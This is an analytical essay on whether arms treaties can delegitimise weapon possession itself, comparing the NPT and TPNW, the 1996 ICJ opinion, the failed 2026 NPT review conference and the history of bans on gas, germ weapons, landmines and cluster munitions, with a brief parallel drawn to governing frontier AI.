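# Delegitimising dangerous technologies: can international agreements target possession itself as well as spread?

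## What does it mean to delegitimise a technology, and how does that differ from limiting its spread?

To delegitimise a technology is to remove the shared belief that holding it, building it or relying on it is acceptable. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), in force since 2021, attempts this by forbidding all its parties to possess nuclear weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, instead limits their spread to new holders by forbidding most states to acquire them.

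The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) uses a date to separate permitted from forbidden holders. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs). Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) has no class of permitted holders. Considine (2019), in *Contests of legitimacy and value*, found that several campaigners at the TPNW negotiations explained their approach by quoting former UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon's remark that there are "no right hands that can handle these wrong weapons".

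Some of these ideas have older names in diplomacy. Non-proliferation means preventing actors that lack a capability from acquiring it. Arms control means agreed limits on the number, type, testing, deployment or use of weapons that the parties may still hold. In an early example, five powers agreed at Washington in 1922 that each could keep a fleet up to a set ceiling. Disarmament means eliminating weapons already held. The Trench's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) uses the term in a stricter sense, "the total elimination of a given weapon category". A universal prohibition forbids the same thing to every party, including parties that never had the weapon, and it can cover things nobody has yet built. A two-tier agreement such as the NPT gives existing holders different duties from everyone else.

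Governments face a similar choice over artificial intelligence (AI). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, though legal drafts define it differently.

### Legality, legitimacy, norms, stigma and taboo

An act is legal if the law permits it, and legitimate if people share the belief that the actor may rightly do it. *Collective Legitimization in International Organizations* (Brewer, 1972) defined legitimacy as a quality of "oughtness", of being right and proper, that people attribute to a political object, which can be an action, a long-standing practice or a status.

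Legality and legitimacy do not always coincide. After the International Court of Justice ruled on South Africa's government of South West Africa, now Namibia, Brewer reports that one observer expected many states to answer that the South African position was possibly legal but certainly not legitimate. India's seizure of the Portuguese colony of Goa in 1961 is the opposite case. The attack conflicted with international law, yet many states accepted it because the United Nations had by then endorsed the principle that colonial rule must end.

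Considine uses a broader definition from the political theorist David Beetham, in which legitimacy consists of rules, normative beliefs and appropriate actions. A treaty changes the rules on the day it enters into force, but beliefs and conduct change later or not at all, so delegitimising a weapon requires changing people's beliefs about it.

A norm is a shared expectation about how actors of a certain kind ought to behave. People break norms, often after weighing up whether it is worth the trouble. A taboo is a norm so strong that people hardly consider breaking it. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald applied the word "taboo" to nuclear weapons in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), which deals with their use, not their possession.

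Stigma is a mark of disapproval that brings social penalties. In *Stigma* (1963), the sociologist Erving Goffman described it as an attribute that deeply discredits the person who bears it. He observed that whether an attribute is discrediting depends on what the people around the bearer expect, and that stigma spreads to those who associate with the bearer. Goffman wrote about people, but both observations also apply to weapons. Armies treated anti-personnel landmines as ordinary equipment for decades, and the mines became shameful without any change in their design. Once a weapon is stigmatised, some of the disapproval can pass to the governments that hold it, the companies that make it and the allies that rely on it.

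Campaigners and scholars use "stigmatise", "delegitimise" and "devalue" almost interchangeably. Nick Ritchie, a researcher on nuclear disarmament at the University of York, has tried to distinguish them. In Considine's summary of his scheme, "devaluing" is the umbrella term. Its shallowest form is reducing the number of weapons and their roles in military plans. A deeper form includes policies such as a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The deepest form challenges the legitimacy and status of the weapon itself, and a government could adopt many of the milder measures without doing this. Ritchie (2017), in *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, places the TPNW in the deepest category. In his account, its supporters stopped trying to change the policies of nuclear-armed states directly and instead tried to change the legal and normative environment around those states,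 to cause a "crisis of legitimacy" for their defence policies.

People can condemn a weapon and still accept that certain states hold it. In September 2017, after a North Korean nuclear test, the American ambassador Nikki Haley told the UN Security Council that being a nuclear power was not about using "those terrible weapons" to threaten others, and added that nuclear powers understand their responsibilities. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, quotes her in the volume that contains Ritchie's chapter. Haley stigmatised the weapons but also affirmed the status of the states that hold them. Considine argues more generally that the stigma on nuclear weapons does not translate directly into a judgement on possession, because the NPT and the diplomatic habits around it already give possession its own standing.

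### What an agreement can forbid

Seven targets recur in weapons agreements: transfer, acquisition, use, threat of use, possession, reliance on an ally's weapons, and development.

Non-proliferation in its basic form combines a ban on transfer with a ban on acquisition. The transfer ban binds suppliers. A state that already has the weapon keeps all of it and promises only not to pass it on, which is an easy promise to make if it wants no more competitors. For those who lack the weapon, the acquisition ban amounts to a ban on possession, while a state with a full arsenal can accept it without giving up anything.

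A ban on using a weapon can leave stockpiles of it lawful. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlaws chemical and bacteriological methods of warfare, but Zanders (2025) explains in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that states remain free to develop, produce and store the weapons. The protocol also bound its parties only "as between themselves". If one side in a war broke the ban, the other could retaliate in kind, and the ban did not protect opponents outside the treaty, such as a colony or an insurgent group. Many governments stated this in formal reservations. Their agreement was close to a promise not to use gas first, so each had a reason to keep some for retaliation.

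Threats deserve separate treatment because of deterrence, the practice of preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. States rely on nuclear arsenals for this every day without firing them. Deterrence would remain lawful under a ban on use alone, but not under a ban on threats.

A ban on possession makes it an offence merely to have the weapons. Parties to the conventions on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) undertake "never under any circumstances" to hold them. Zanders points out that this commits each state separately, whatever its enemies do, so a state can no longer justify keeping a stockpile for retaliation. Most parties to the Geneva Protocol have since withdrawn their reservations to avoid contradicting the later conventions.

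Umbrella states, such as Japan, have no nuclear weapons but rely on an ally's for their defence. The TPNW bans its parties from allowing another state to station nuclear weapons on their territory, and from assisting or encouraging anyone in a forbidden activity. Neither it nor the other treaties compared here have an express clause on reliance, so whether an alliance built on nuclear deterrence counts as encouragement is a question of interpretation.

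A ban on development, the earliest stage, can take effect before anyone holds the finished weapon, but it is hard to enforce. When the League of Nations first discussed poison gas in 1920, its military advisers considered a ban on laboratory research out of the question. The French delegate René Viviani argued that nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, and that preventing manufacture would be harder for gas than for guns because of what the gases are made of.

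The table below compares the main agreements by these targets. "Yes" means the agreement forbids the activity. Reliance has no column because no agreement in the table names it.

| Agreement | Transfer | Acquisition | Use | Threat of use | Possession | Development | Same duties for all parties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol (1925) | No | No | Yes, in war between parties | No | No | No | Yes |
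| NPT (1968) | Yes | Yes, except for the five recognised holders | No | No | Only through the ban on acquisition | Manufacture, except by the five | No |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Yes | Yes | In effect | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but bans military preparations for use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
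| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TPNW (2017) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The biological convention's central article does not mention use, but UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* describes use as "effectively" prohibited, since a state that may not possess a biological weapon can hardly use one lawfully. The Chemical Weapons Convention, as reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *CWC Treaty*, separately bans military preparations for use, which comes closer to a ban on threats than anything in the older treaties.

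The NPT is the only agreement in the table with unequal duties. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, so equal duties do not make a ban universal. In 2019, by Considine's count, 32 UN member states were outside the Mine Ban Treaty, including China, Russia and the United States. The NPT Briefing Book's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) lists 95 signatures and 74 ratifications for the TPNW at 10 March 2026, none of them by the nine nuclear-armed states. An equal treaty that every holder refuses to join leaves the world split between states with the weapon and states without it, much as the NPT does, except that the states without it have not agreed to the split.

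### Three claims that need separate evidence

Arguments for and against ban treaties tend to run three claims together:

- An agreement can change what people regard as legitimate.
- A change in legitimacy changes what states do.
- An agreement that only limits spread raises the standing of those who already hold the weapon.

*Collective Legitimization as a Political Function of the United Nations* (Claude, 1966) is a classic source for the idea that agreements can change legitimacy. Inis Claude, an American scholar of international organisation, observed that states had come to use the UN as "a dispenser of politically significant approval and disapproval". A government that wins a vote there gains support for its claims and policies, even if the vote compels nobody to act. Claude called this collective legitimisation, and a body that can grant approval can also withhold or withdraw it.

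Brewer argued that such approval counts for more, other things being equal, when an organization has more members, because a wide vote looks like a moral consensus. Influence must also be spread among the members. Brewer thought that the Organization of American States and the Warsaw Pact could confer little legitimacy because observers saw each as dominated by a single country. The effect also depends on the audience, since one government may defer to the UN on a subject where another ignores it. By these standards, the TPNW's disapproval carries real but uneven weight. The treaty has many members and no dominant one, but the audiences whose beliefs would have to change, those in the nuclear-armed and umbrella states, are the least inclined to accept its judgement.

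When a treaty and disapproval exist together, it is also hard to tell whether the treaty created the disapproval or recorded it. The preamble of the Geneva Protocol states that general opinion had already "justly condemned" gas warfare, yet Zanders credits the Protocol with preparing the ground for the full bans that followed decades later. Both can be true if the treaty turned a general revulsion into a fixed standard that people could later appeal to.

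Losing legitimacy does not necessarily change a state's behaviour, since a government may know that others disapprove of its arsenal and keep it anyway. Brewer gives a reason to expect at least some effect: a state needs fewer diplomatic resources to win support when others accept its conduct as rightful. Landmines provide some evidence. Considine cites the political scientist Adam Bower, who found that the great powers outside the Mine Ban Treaty had adapted both their behaviour and how they justified it. Those powers, however, did not defend the mine as a legitimate weapon, whereas the United States, Britain and France do defend nuclear deterrence. When the TPNW was adopted in 2017, the three jointly declared that they would never join.

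A change in behaviour can have other causes. Armies give up weapons that are no longer militarily useful. In the nuclear case, the historian Lawrence Freedman, whom Considine discusses, lists non-use, non-proliferation and deterrence itself as norms that have helped to prevent nuclear war. The most informative cases are those where states gave up a weapon their own military still wanted.

The claim about holders describes a form of entrenchment, the effect by which an agreement makes the position of existing holders more secure or more accepted. These two effects need different evidence. An agreement could make holders more secure by leaving them with fewer rivals, even if other states condemned them for having the weapon, but it makes them more accepted only if it changes beliefs about who may rightly hold it. Critics who say that the NPT legitimises five arsenals therefore assume that agreements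 can change legitimacy. They cannot consistently dismiss the TPNW on the ground that treaties have no effect, although they may still think that it is the wrong treaty or has the wrong members.

States that impose unequal duties can also come under pressure to accept those duties themselves. In 1919 the Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to possess, manufacture or import chemical weapons, while the victors accepted no such ban. But the treaty justified Germany's disarmament as a step towards "a general limitation of the armaments of all nations". Zanders recounts that states that wanted Germany to be an equal member of the League of Nations later asked whether the ban affected their own legal duties too.

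## Does the Non-Proliferation Treaty make five states' nuclear weapons legitimate?

The NPT does not forbid its five recognised holders to keep nuclear weapons, but no article gives them a right to do so. Governments have disagreed for decades about what this implies. Britain has claimed that the treaty entitles it to its arsenal, while many states without nuclear weapons see the five arsenals as a temporary situation that the holders promised to end. The treaty's wording favours the second view, but events since 1995 have mostly favoured the holders.

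### Who owes what under the treaty

In the text UNODA publishes, Article I bans the five nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons and from helping or encouraging other states to get them. It does not limit how many weapons the five may build or where they may deploy them.

Article II bans every other party from acquiring "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons. This wording matters because engineers in the 1960s hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, and a device built for digging would also work as a bomb. Article V offered states that gave up such devices the benefits of peaceful explosions at a low price, with no charge for research.

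Articles I and II also cover "control" over the weapons, which has led to a long argument about American bombs in Europe. Egeland's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Road to Prohibition* (2017), lists Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey as hosts. According to Vedomosti's *Почему США, Россия и другие не договорились на конференции по ядерному оружию* (2026), NATO tells critics that these arrangements predate the treaty and so do not breach it.

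Article III requires the states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the consent of every nuclear-weapon state party, so any one of the five can block a change to the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state.

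Article IV protects the right of all parties to peaceful nuclear energy. Article VI requires "each of the Parties" to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament, which would also cover conventional forces.

### A right to possess, or only a category?

In February 2007, while his government was seeking approval to replace the submarines that carry Britain's Trident nuclear missiles, Prime Minister Tony Blair told the House of Commons that the NPT made clear Britain's right to possess nuclear weapons. His government's December 2006 white paper had argued more carefully that the treaty recognised Britain as a nuclear-weapon state, set no timetable for disarmament and did not prohibit updating existing forces. Other governments had gone further before the International Court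 of Justice in 1995, arguing that the NPT's parties had accepted possession by the five states, and that this meant accepting that the weapons might sometimes be used.

The structure of the treaty gives this view some support. Other members are barred from acquiring nuclear weapons, while the five are barred from passing theirs on but not from having them, so the drafters must have expected the five to keep them for some time. Even writers who aren't trying to defend the arsenals say the treaty permits them. Egeland writes that the five are "permitted, implicitly" to possess nuclear weapons for an unspecified period, and Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls them the only countries "permitted to possess" nuclear weapons under the treaty.

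But permission of this kind is much weaker than a right. A state is generally free to do what no rule forbids, and the NPT left the five with the freedom they had before 1968. A right to possess nuclear weapons would oblige other states to respect that possession, so outlawing the weapons would wrong the states that hold them. The treaty explicitly refers to a right to peaceful nuclear energy, a right of regional groups to exclude nuclear weapons from their territories, and a right to withdraw, but it mentions no right to possess nuclear weapons.

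Article IX(3) is also hard to read as a licence to possess nuclear weapons, because it ignores what a state holds today. It defines a nuclear-weapon state, "for the purposes of this Treaty", as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Britain would still meet that definition if it scrapped its last warhead tomorrow. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, and joined the treaty in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

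Article VI is the main evidence that the drafters meant possession to end, although its wording leaves the five states wide discretion. It requires negotiations but sets no date for finishing them, and the phrase "at an early date" applies to ending the arms race, not to disarmament. The preamble includes the liquidation of all existing stockpiles as a goal, but "pursuant to" a treaty on general and complete disarmament. A government that wants to keep its arsenal can therefore argue that nuclear disarmament must wait for a much wider agreement that nobody is negotiating.

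Not all five states publicly claim a right to possess nuclear weapons. China told the 2026 review conference that it had always stood for their "complete prohibition and thorough destruction" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I (Nuclear Disarmament)*, 2026). Yet Chatham House reports that China's nuclear build-up is accelerating, so a government can deny that anyone has a right to keep these weapons for ever while still acquiring more.

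Legitimacy depends on shared belief, so a weak legal reading can still confer it if enough people accept that reading. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, the UN Security Council recalled in resolution 1172 that under the NPT neither country could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state. The five states that hold this status are also the Council's permanent members. A definition written to classify the treaty's own parties had become a rank that the Council could refuse to states outside the treaty.

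### What the International Court of Justice decided in 1996

The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. It did not ask about possession. The Court's advisory opinion of July 1996 carries authority but does not bind states as a judgment between them would.

All the judges agreed that no rule specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons. By eleven votes to three, they also found no comprehensive and universal ban on such threat or use. Any use would have to respect the UN Charter's limits on force and the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. The judges split seven to seven on the central paragraph, and President Mohammed Bedjaoui carried it with his casting vote. There the Court held that threat or use would "generally" violate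 the laws of war, but that it could not say definitively whether a state might lawfully resort to nuclear weapons in extreme self-defence, when its survival is at stake.

Ten of the fourteen judges were prepared to call the use of nuclear weapons unlawful at least in general, even though the vote on the paragraph was tied. Three of the seven who voted against it, Christopher Weeramantry, Mohamed Shahabuddeen and Abdul Koroma, did so because they thought the use of nuclear weapons was unlawful without exception.

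The Court did not adopt the argument that accepting possession under the NPT meant accepting use. It also declined to rule on the policy of deterrence. It observed that the treaties limiting the acquisition, testing and deployment of nuclear weapons could foreshadow a general ban on use, but did not amount to one. It did not decide whether the five states may lawfully possess their weapons.

In their clearest finding, the judges held unanimously that Article VI requires states to pursue nuclear disarmament negotiations in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. The treaty's own verb is only "pursue", so a state could claim to satisfy the text by negotiating forever without result, but that would not satisfy the Court's reading. Supporters of the five states could reply that nobody had asked the Court about Article VI.

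The Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, tried to turn the opinion into a binding ruling. In 2014 it filed applications against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance. In 2016 the Court dismissed those three cases because it found no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. Another casting vote decided the British case, after the judges divided eight to eight. No court has yet decided whether any of the five is in breach of Article VI.

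### The bargains of 1995 and 2000

Article X of the NPT required a conference after twenty-five years, at which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Fixed periods would have given the states without nuclear weapons a regular chance to demand progress on disarmament as a condition of renewal. Those states lost that leverage on 11 May 1995, when the conference extended the treaty indefinitely.

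The five nuclear-weapon states had to give something in return for the treaty's extension. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) describes an extension package of three decisions and a resolution. One decision strengthened the five-yearly reviews. Another set out principles, including "systematic and progressive efforts" by the nuclear-weapon states to reduce their weapons, with elimination as the ultimate goal. The resolution called for a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction.

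Those who claim a right to possess nuclear weapons can argue that a permanent treaty with two classes of member makes the classes permanent. The usual reply is that extending the treaty indefinitely does not imply indefinite possession. The text supports this reply, because the 1995 decision also made permanent the Article VI duty to pursue disarmament negotiations. But the decision removed a date on which the other states could enforce that duty.

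They won stronger wording at the 2000 review conference, which agreed on thirteen practical steps. These included an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to accomplish the total elimination of their arsenals, whereas Article VI commits all parties to pursue negotiations. The conference dealt with general and complete disarmament in a separate step, which made it harder for the five to argue that nuclear disarmament must wait until every country's army is disarmed. The parties referred to the undertaking again in their 2010 action plan.

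But the undertaking was a political commitment, not an amendment to the treaty, and it had no deadline and no procedure for checking progress. The arsenals have shrunk since the Cold War, largely because the United States and Russia cut theirs. Nine states still held 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute count reported in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball (2026) argues that none of the five can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI.

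### India and the exemption of 2008

India refused to join the NPT from the start, objecting that it permanently divided states into those allowed nuclear weapons and those forbidden them. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister and later foreign minister, called the regime "nuclear apartheid" in a 1998 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, published a few months after India's nuclear tests. He argued that if deterrence kept the five nuclear-weapon states safe, it could not be wrong for India to want the same protection, and that if the weapons were unacceptable, the five should give them up too.

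His argument would justify abolishing all nuclear weapons as readily as it would justify India's bomb. India had called for abolition for decades, but after 1998 it built its own arsenal.

India cannot join the treaty as a recognised nuclear-weapon state because it first exploded a nuclear device in 1974, seven years after the treaty's cutoff. It could join only by giving up its weapons. The 1974 explosion also led supplier countries to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports. From 1992 the group required most customers without recognised nuclear-weapon status to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities. The principles adopted with the NPT's extension in 1995 supported the same condition for new supply arrangements.

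In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India, after strong pressure from the United States. India agreed to separate its civil and military facilities, put the civil ones under safeguards and maintain its moratorium on testing. It kept its weapons and the facilities that supplied them. Supporters argued, correctly, that the deal brought more of India's nuclear industry under inspection. Critics replied that imported uranium for civil reactors would free India's own limited supply for bombs, and that India had received a benefit of treaty membership without accepting the treaty's main duty.

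The exemption changed how governments treated an arsenal outside the NPT, but it did not make India a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. Suppliers could still comply with Article III because they sold only to facilities under safeguards. In a 2005 joint statement, the United States had already called India "a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology". This acceptance was based on India's conduct and political usefulness, and did not require a nuclear test before 1967. It weakens the idea that the NPT alone determines whose weapons count as legitimate. It also lends some support to Singh's complaint, because a few powerful governments had decided which exception to make.

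### Can protest make the inequality more stable?

States without nuclear weapons have protested the two-tier arrangement since it began, and they have won many new meetings, committees and declarations. Egeland argues that these victories helped preserve the inequality they were meant to challenge.

Egeland identifies three waves of new or expanded disarmament forums, in 1975–78, 1991–99 and 2013–17. Each followed what he calls a crisis of legitimacy, when states without nuclear weapons became unwilling to accept their lower legal status. The new institutions gave these states a place to resist and some recognition as equals. Their discontent then eased and the nuclear order regained acceptance, while the nuclear-armed states kept their arsenals. The first wave included the General Assembly's special session on disarmament in 1978. He places the 1996 advisory opinion and the renewal of the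 NPT in the second, and dates the return of acceptance to the 2000 review conference and its "euphoria".

Egeland notes that no nuclear warhead has ever been dismantled as a direct result of multilateral negotiations. The growing number of forums is therefore hard to explain by their success at disarmament, and it is more plausible that states valued them for recognition.

It is less certain that the forums stabilised the hierarchy, as Egeland argues. Showing this would require knowing that discontent would have threatened the hierarchy without them, and there are only three waves to judge by. States may have stayed in the treaty mainly because it kept their neighbours from building bombs. The concessions also had substance, since the unequivocal undertaking may have calmed critics in 2000 but gave them a standard that they have used against the five ever since. Egeland thought that the TPNW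 might break the cycle because it rejects the division of states into two ranks.

### Three failed review conferences

Review conferences adopt their final documents by consensus, and the last three ended without agreeing on one. Goodman (2026) points out in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the immediate obstacle each time was a regional dispute.

In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Arab states had been promised action on the zone twenty years earlier, as part of the package that secured the treaty's indefinite extension. In 2022 Russia rejected references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which its forces had seized in Ukraine, but disarmament was also in trouble by then. Project Ploughshares' *Death by a Thousand Red Lines* describes how the conference was clearly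 going to miss even modest expectations well before the Russian delegation spoke.

The 2026 conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May, during a crisis over Iran. The United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a war that President Donald Trump said was meant to stop Iran from developing a nuclear weapon. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that Iran had enriched uranium to near weapons grade, insisted its programme was civilian, and had not let inspectors into the sites bombed in June 2025.

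Each side wanted the final document to condemn the other. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* recounts that the first draft recorded "grave concerns" about attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities. That reference soon disappeared, as did criticism of Iran's failure to comply with its safeguards duties. A single paragraph remained, in brackets to show that delegates had not agreed on it. It included the line "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

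According to diplomats cited in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the American delegation insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected this language and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the document forward. He said that no single state had blocked consensus and that more than one section had caused difficulties, but he called the Iran paragraph "a very important reason" for the failure.

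The line about Iran also went further than the treaty by saying "never". Article II forbids Iran to acquire nuclear weapons only while it is a party, and Article X lets any party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Iran would have accepted, by name, a heavier commitment than any other state without nuclear weapons, in a document that did not mention the attacks on it by two nuclear-armed states.

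While Iran and the United States fought over that paragraph, the five were weakening the disarmament section. Kimball reports that they "methodically" forced out any passage committing them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to hold urgent discussions. The final draft called on them to hold "constructive dialogue" that could help future arms control talks. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) shows that the first draft included the principle that indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession, but the final draft left it out. The final draft also omitted criticism of the growth and modernisation of arsenals, and language on no first use.

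In open debate on 18 May, Russia proposed deleting a reference to Article VI from a paragraph on irreversibility, verifiability and transparency (United Nations, *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation*, 2026, automatic transcript). The change was meant to apply these principles to every duty under the treaty, not to disarmament in particular. At the same meeting, the United States asked for the next paragraph to stress non-proliferation. Both countries, which had blamed each other for the arms race, were moving attention away from their own disarmament obligations.

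In *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, published by the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, Sethi and Samudra (2026) note a smaller change. In 2010 the parties expressed concern about the consequences of "any use" of nuclear weapons, but by the third draft of 2026 this had become "the use".

The other states, by a large majority, kept support for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the text despite American opposition. They had less success in challenging possession itself. Brazil told the conference that "indefinite possession of nuclear weapons by a few" could not remain the organising principle of international security, according to the newsletter NPT News in Review. When the states without nuclear weapons complained about Article VI, the holders answered that the international situation stood in the way, Vedomosti reports.

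Commentators disagree about how much weight to give the Iran dispute. Goodman concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional issues. Sethi and Samudra blame structural problems in the treaty that have worsened for decades. BASIC, a British research group on nuclear policy, thinks that pressuring would-be holders while being patient with existing ones does more damage than any single crisis. Chatham House names Iran as the primary cause but suspects that another dispute might have blocked the text anyway.

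The deadlock on the last day of the treaty's eleventh review conference was about Iran. The dispute over disarmament remained unresolved, but the five nuclear-weapon states had largely got their way by then. The New Agenda Coalition, a group of six states that presses for disarmament, complained afterwards that the side seeking disarmament had shown most of the flexibility. The American representative told the closing session that his government had been prepared to accept the final draft. By Kimball's account, that draft would have reaffirmed the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010. It contained no new commitment by the five to negotiate away any of their weapons.

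## How did gas, germ weapons, landmines and cluster bombs lose their legitimacy?

The five recognised nuclear powers have undertaken to eliminate their arsenals but have not done so. Governments have written treaties that forbid every party to possess four other kinds of weapon: biological weapons (1972), chemical weapons (1993), anti-personnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), which are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter many smaller explosives over a wide area. In each case, people first had to persuade governments to treat the weapon differently from others. The ban on possessing landmines came five years after an organised campaign began, while the ban on possessing gas weapons took most of a century.

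The bans have changed how most states behave, including some that never joined. But they did not stop a secret Soviet germ weapons programme or gas attacks in Syria, and since 2025 there have been six European withdrawals from the two newest treaties, which ban landmines and cluster bombs.

### How a norm spreads

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink describe three stages in the life of a norm in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). In the first, "norm entrepreneurs" campaign for a new standard of conduct. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the Red Cross. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from and must win over some governments.

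If enough governments agree, the norm reaches a tipping point and spreads rapidly. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that this rarely happens before about a third of all states have accepted it. Votes for women spread this way. The first twenty states took more than eighty years, up to 1930, to adopt them, and some 48 more followed in the next twenty years. Which states accept the norm also matters. A state is "critical" if the norm's aim would fail without it, or if it has unusual moral standing, as South Africa had under Nelson Mandela.

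During the rapid spread, governments join partly because others have joined. They want approval abroad, which helps them at home, and their leaders want to belong and be well thought of. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. This is close to the idea of a taboo described in section 1.

Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody has explained why tipping points occur or how to predict one. Their stages also run in one direction. They say that many norms never reach a tipping point, but say little about norms that spread widely and then lose ground.

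One useful test of whether a norm exists is what governments feel obliged to explain. The United States stayed out of the landmine treaty but kept giving reasons why it needed mines in South Korea; it would not have needed to justify itself if there were no norm against landmines.

Richard Price, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, studied two of these cases in his book *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) and in a 1998 article on landmines, *Reversing the Gun Sights*. Together, the cases suggest a sequence. Supporters of a ban define the weapon as a separate category, document the harm it does, and shift the burden of proof on to those who want to keep it. If the official forum is blocked, they form a coalition and write the ban outside it. Then they increase the pressure on states that stay out. The landmine campaign followed this order closely, while gas lost its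 legitimacy in a much less orderly way.

### How gas became a separate category

Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* dates the first written European rule against poison to a Franco-German treaty of 1675. In 1899, governments meeting at The Hague extended the idea to shells that spread asphyxiating gas, which no army yet had. Their declaration did not prevent gas warfare in the First World War. German forces released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, from cylinders instead of shells, and both sides used gas until the end of the war.

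Gas was not obviously worse than the other weapons of the First World War. *The World's Red Line* (Price, 2013) points out that veterans disagreed about it. Wilfred Owen's best-known poem is about a gas attack, but the soldiers in Erich Maria Remarque's *All Quiet on the Western Front* fear tanks more than gas. The American Legion, a veterans' association, declared in 1926 that gas was one of the most humane weapons of war. Gas was also unusually easy to defend against, as *Norms and Deterrence* (Price and Tannenwald, 1996) notes.

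They attribute the special status of gas largely to accident. After the war, chemical manufacturers and the army departments responsible for gas exaggerated its dangers, especially in the United States and Britain. The manufacturers wanted tariffs against foreign competitors, and the departments wanted to survive peacetime budget cuts. Opponents of gas repeated the exaggerations, so the public heard no other view, and the resulting fear led to demands for a ban.

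At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon, with limits only on its use against cities and other large civilian populations. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through an absolute ban on first use instead. Price and Tannenwald argue that the delegates accepted it because they thought it only repeated earlier law and would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. The Washington treaty never took effect, but diplomats reused its gas clause in the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

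The burden of proof then moved slowly from those who opposed gas to those who used it. In 1915 Germany had argued openly that gas was no crueller than blowing men apart with artillery. In the US Senate's debate on the Geneva Protocol, David Reed of Pennsylvania argued that it was kinder to blind enemies for an hour than to riddle them with shrapnel. Neither Italy, which used gas against Ethiopia in 1935–36, nor Iraq, which used it against Iran in the 1980s, claimed that it was humane. Iraq admitted using gas only in the last year of that war, when it said that it supported the general rule against gas but had a right to defend its territory.

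Price and Tannenwald take this change in the excuses as evidence that the taboo had strengthened, which is reasonable, although Iranians were still gassed. They also describe a less admirable side of the norm. From 1899 it distinguished "civilised" states, which owed restraint to one another, from everyone else. Italy defended its attacks on Ethiopia by saying that the country did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation.

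### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

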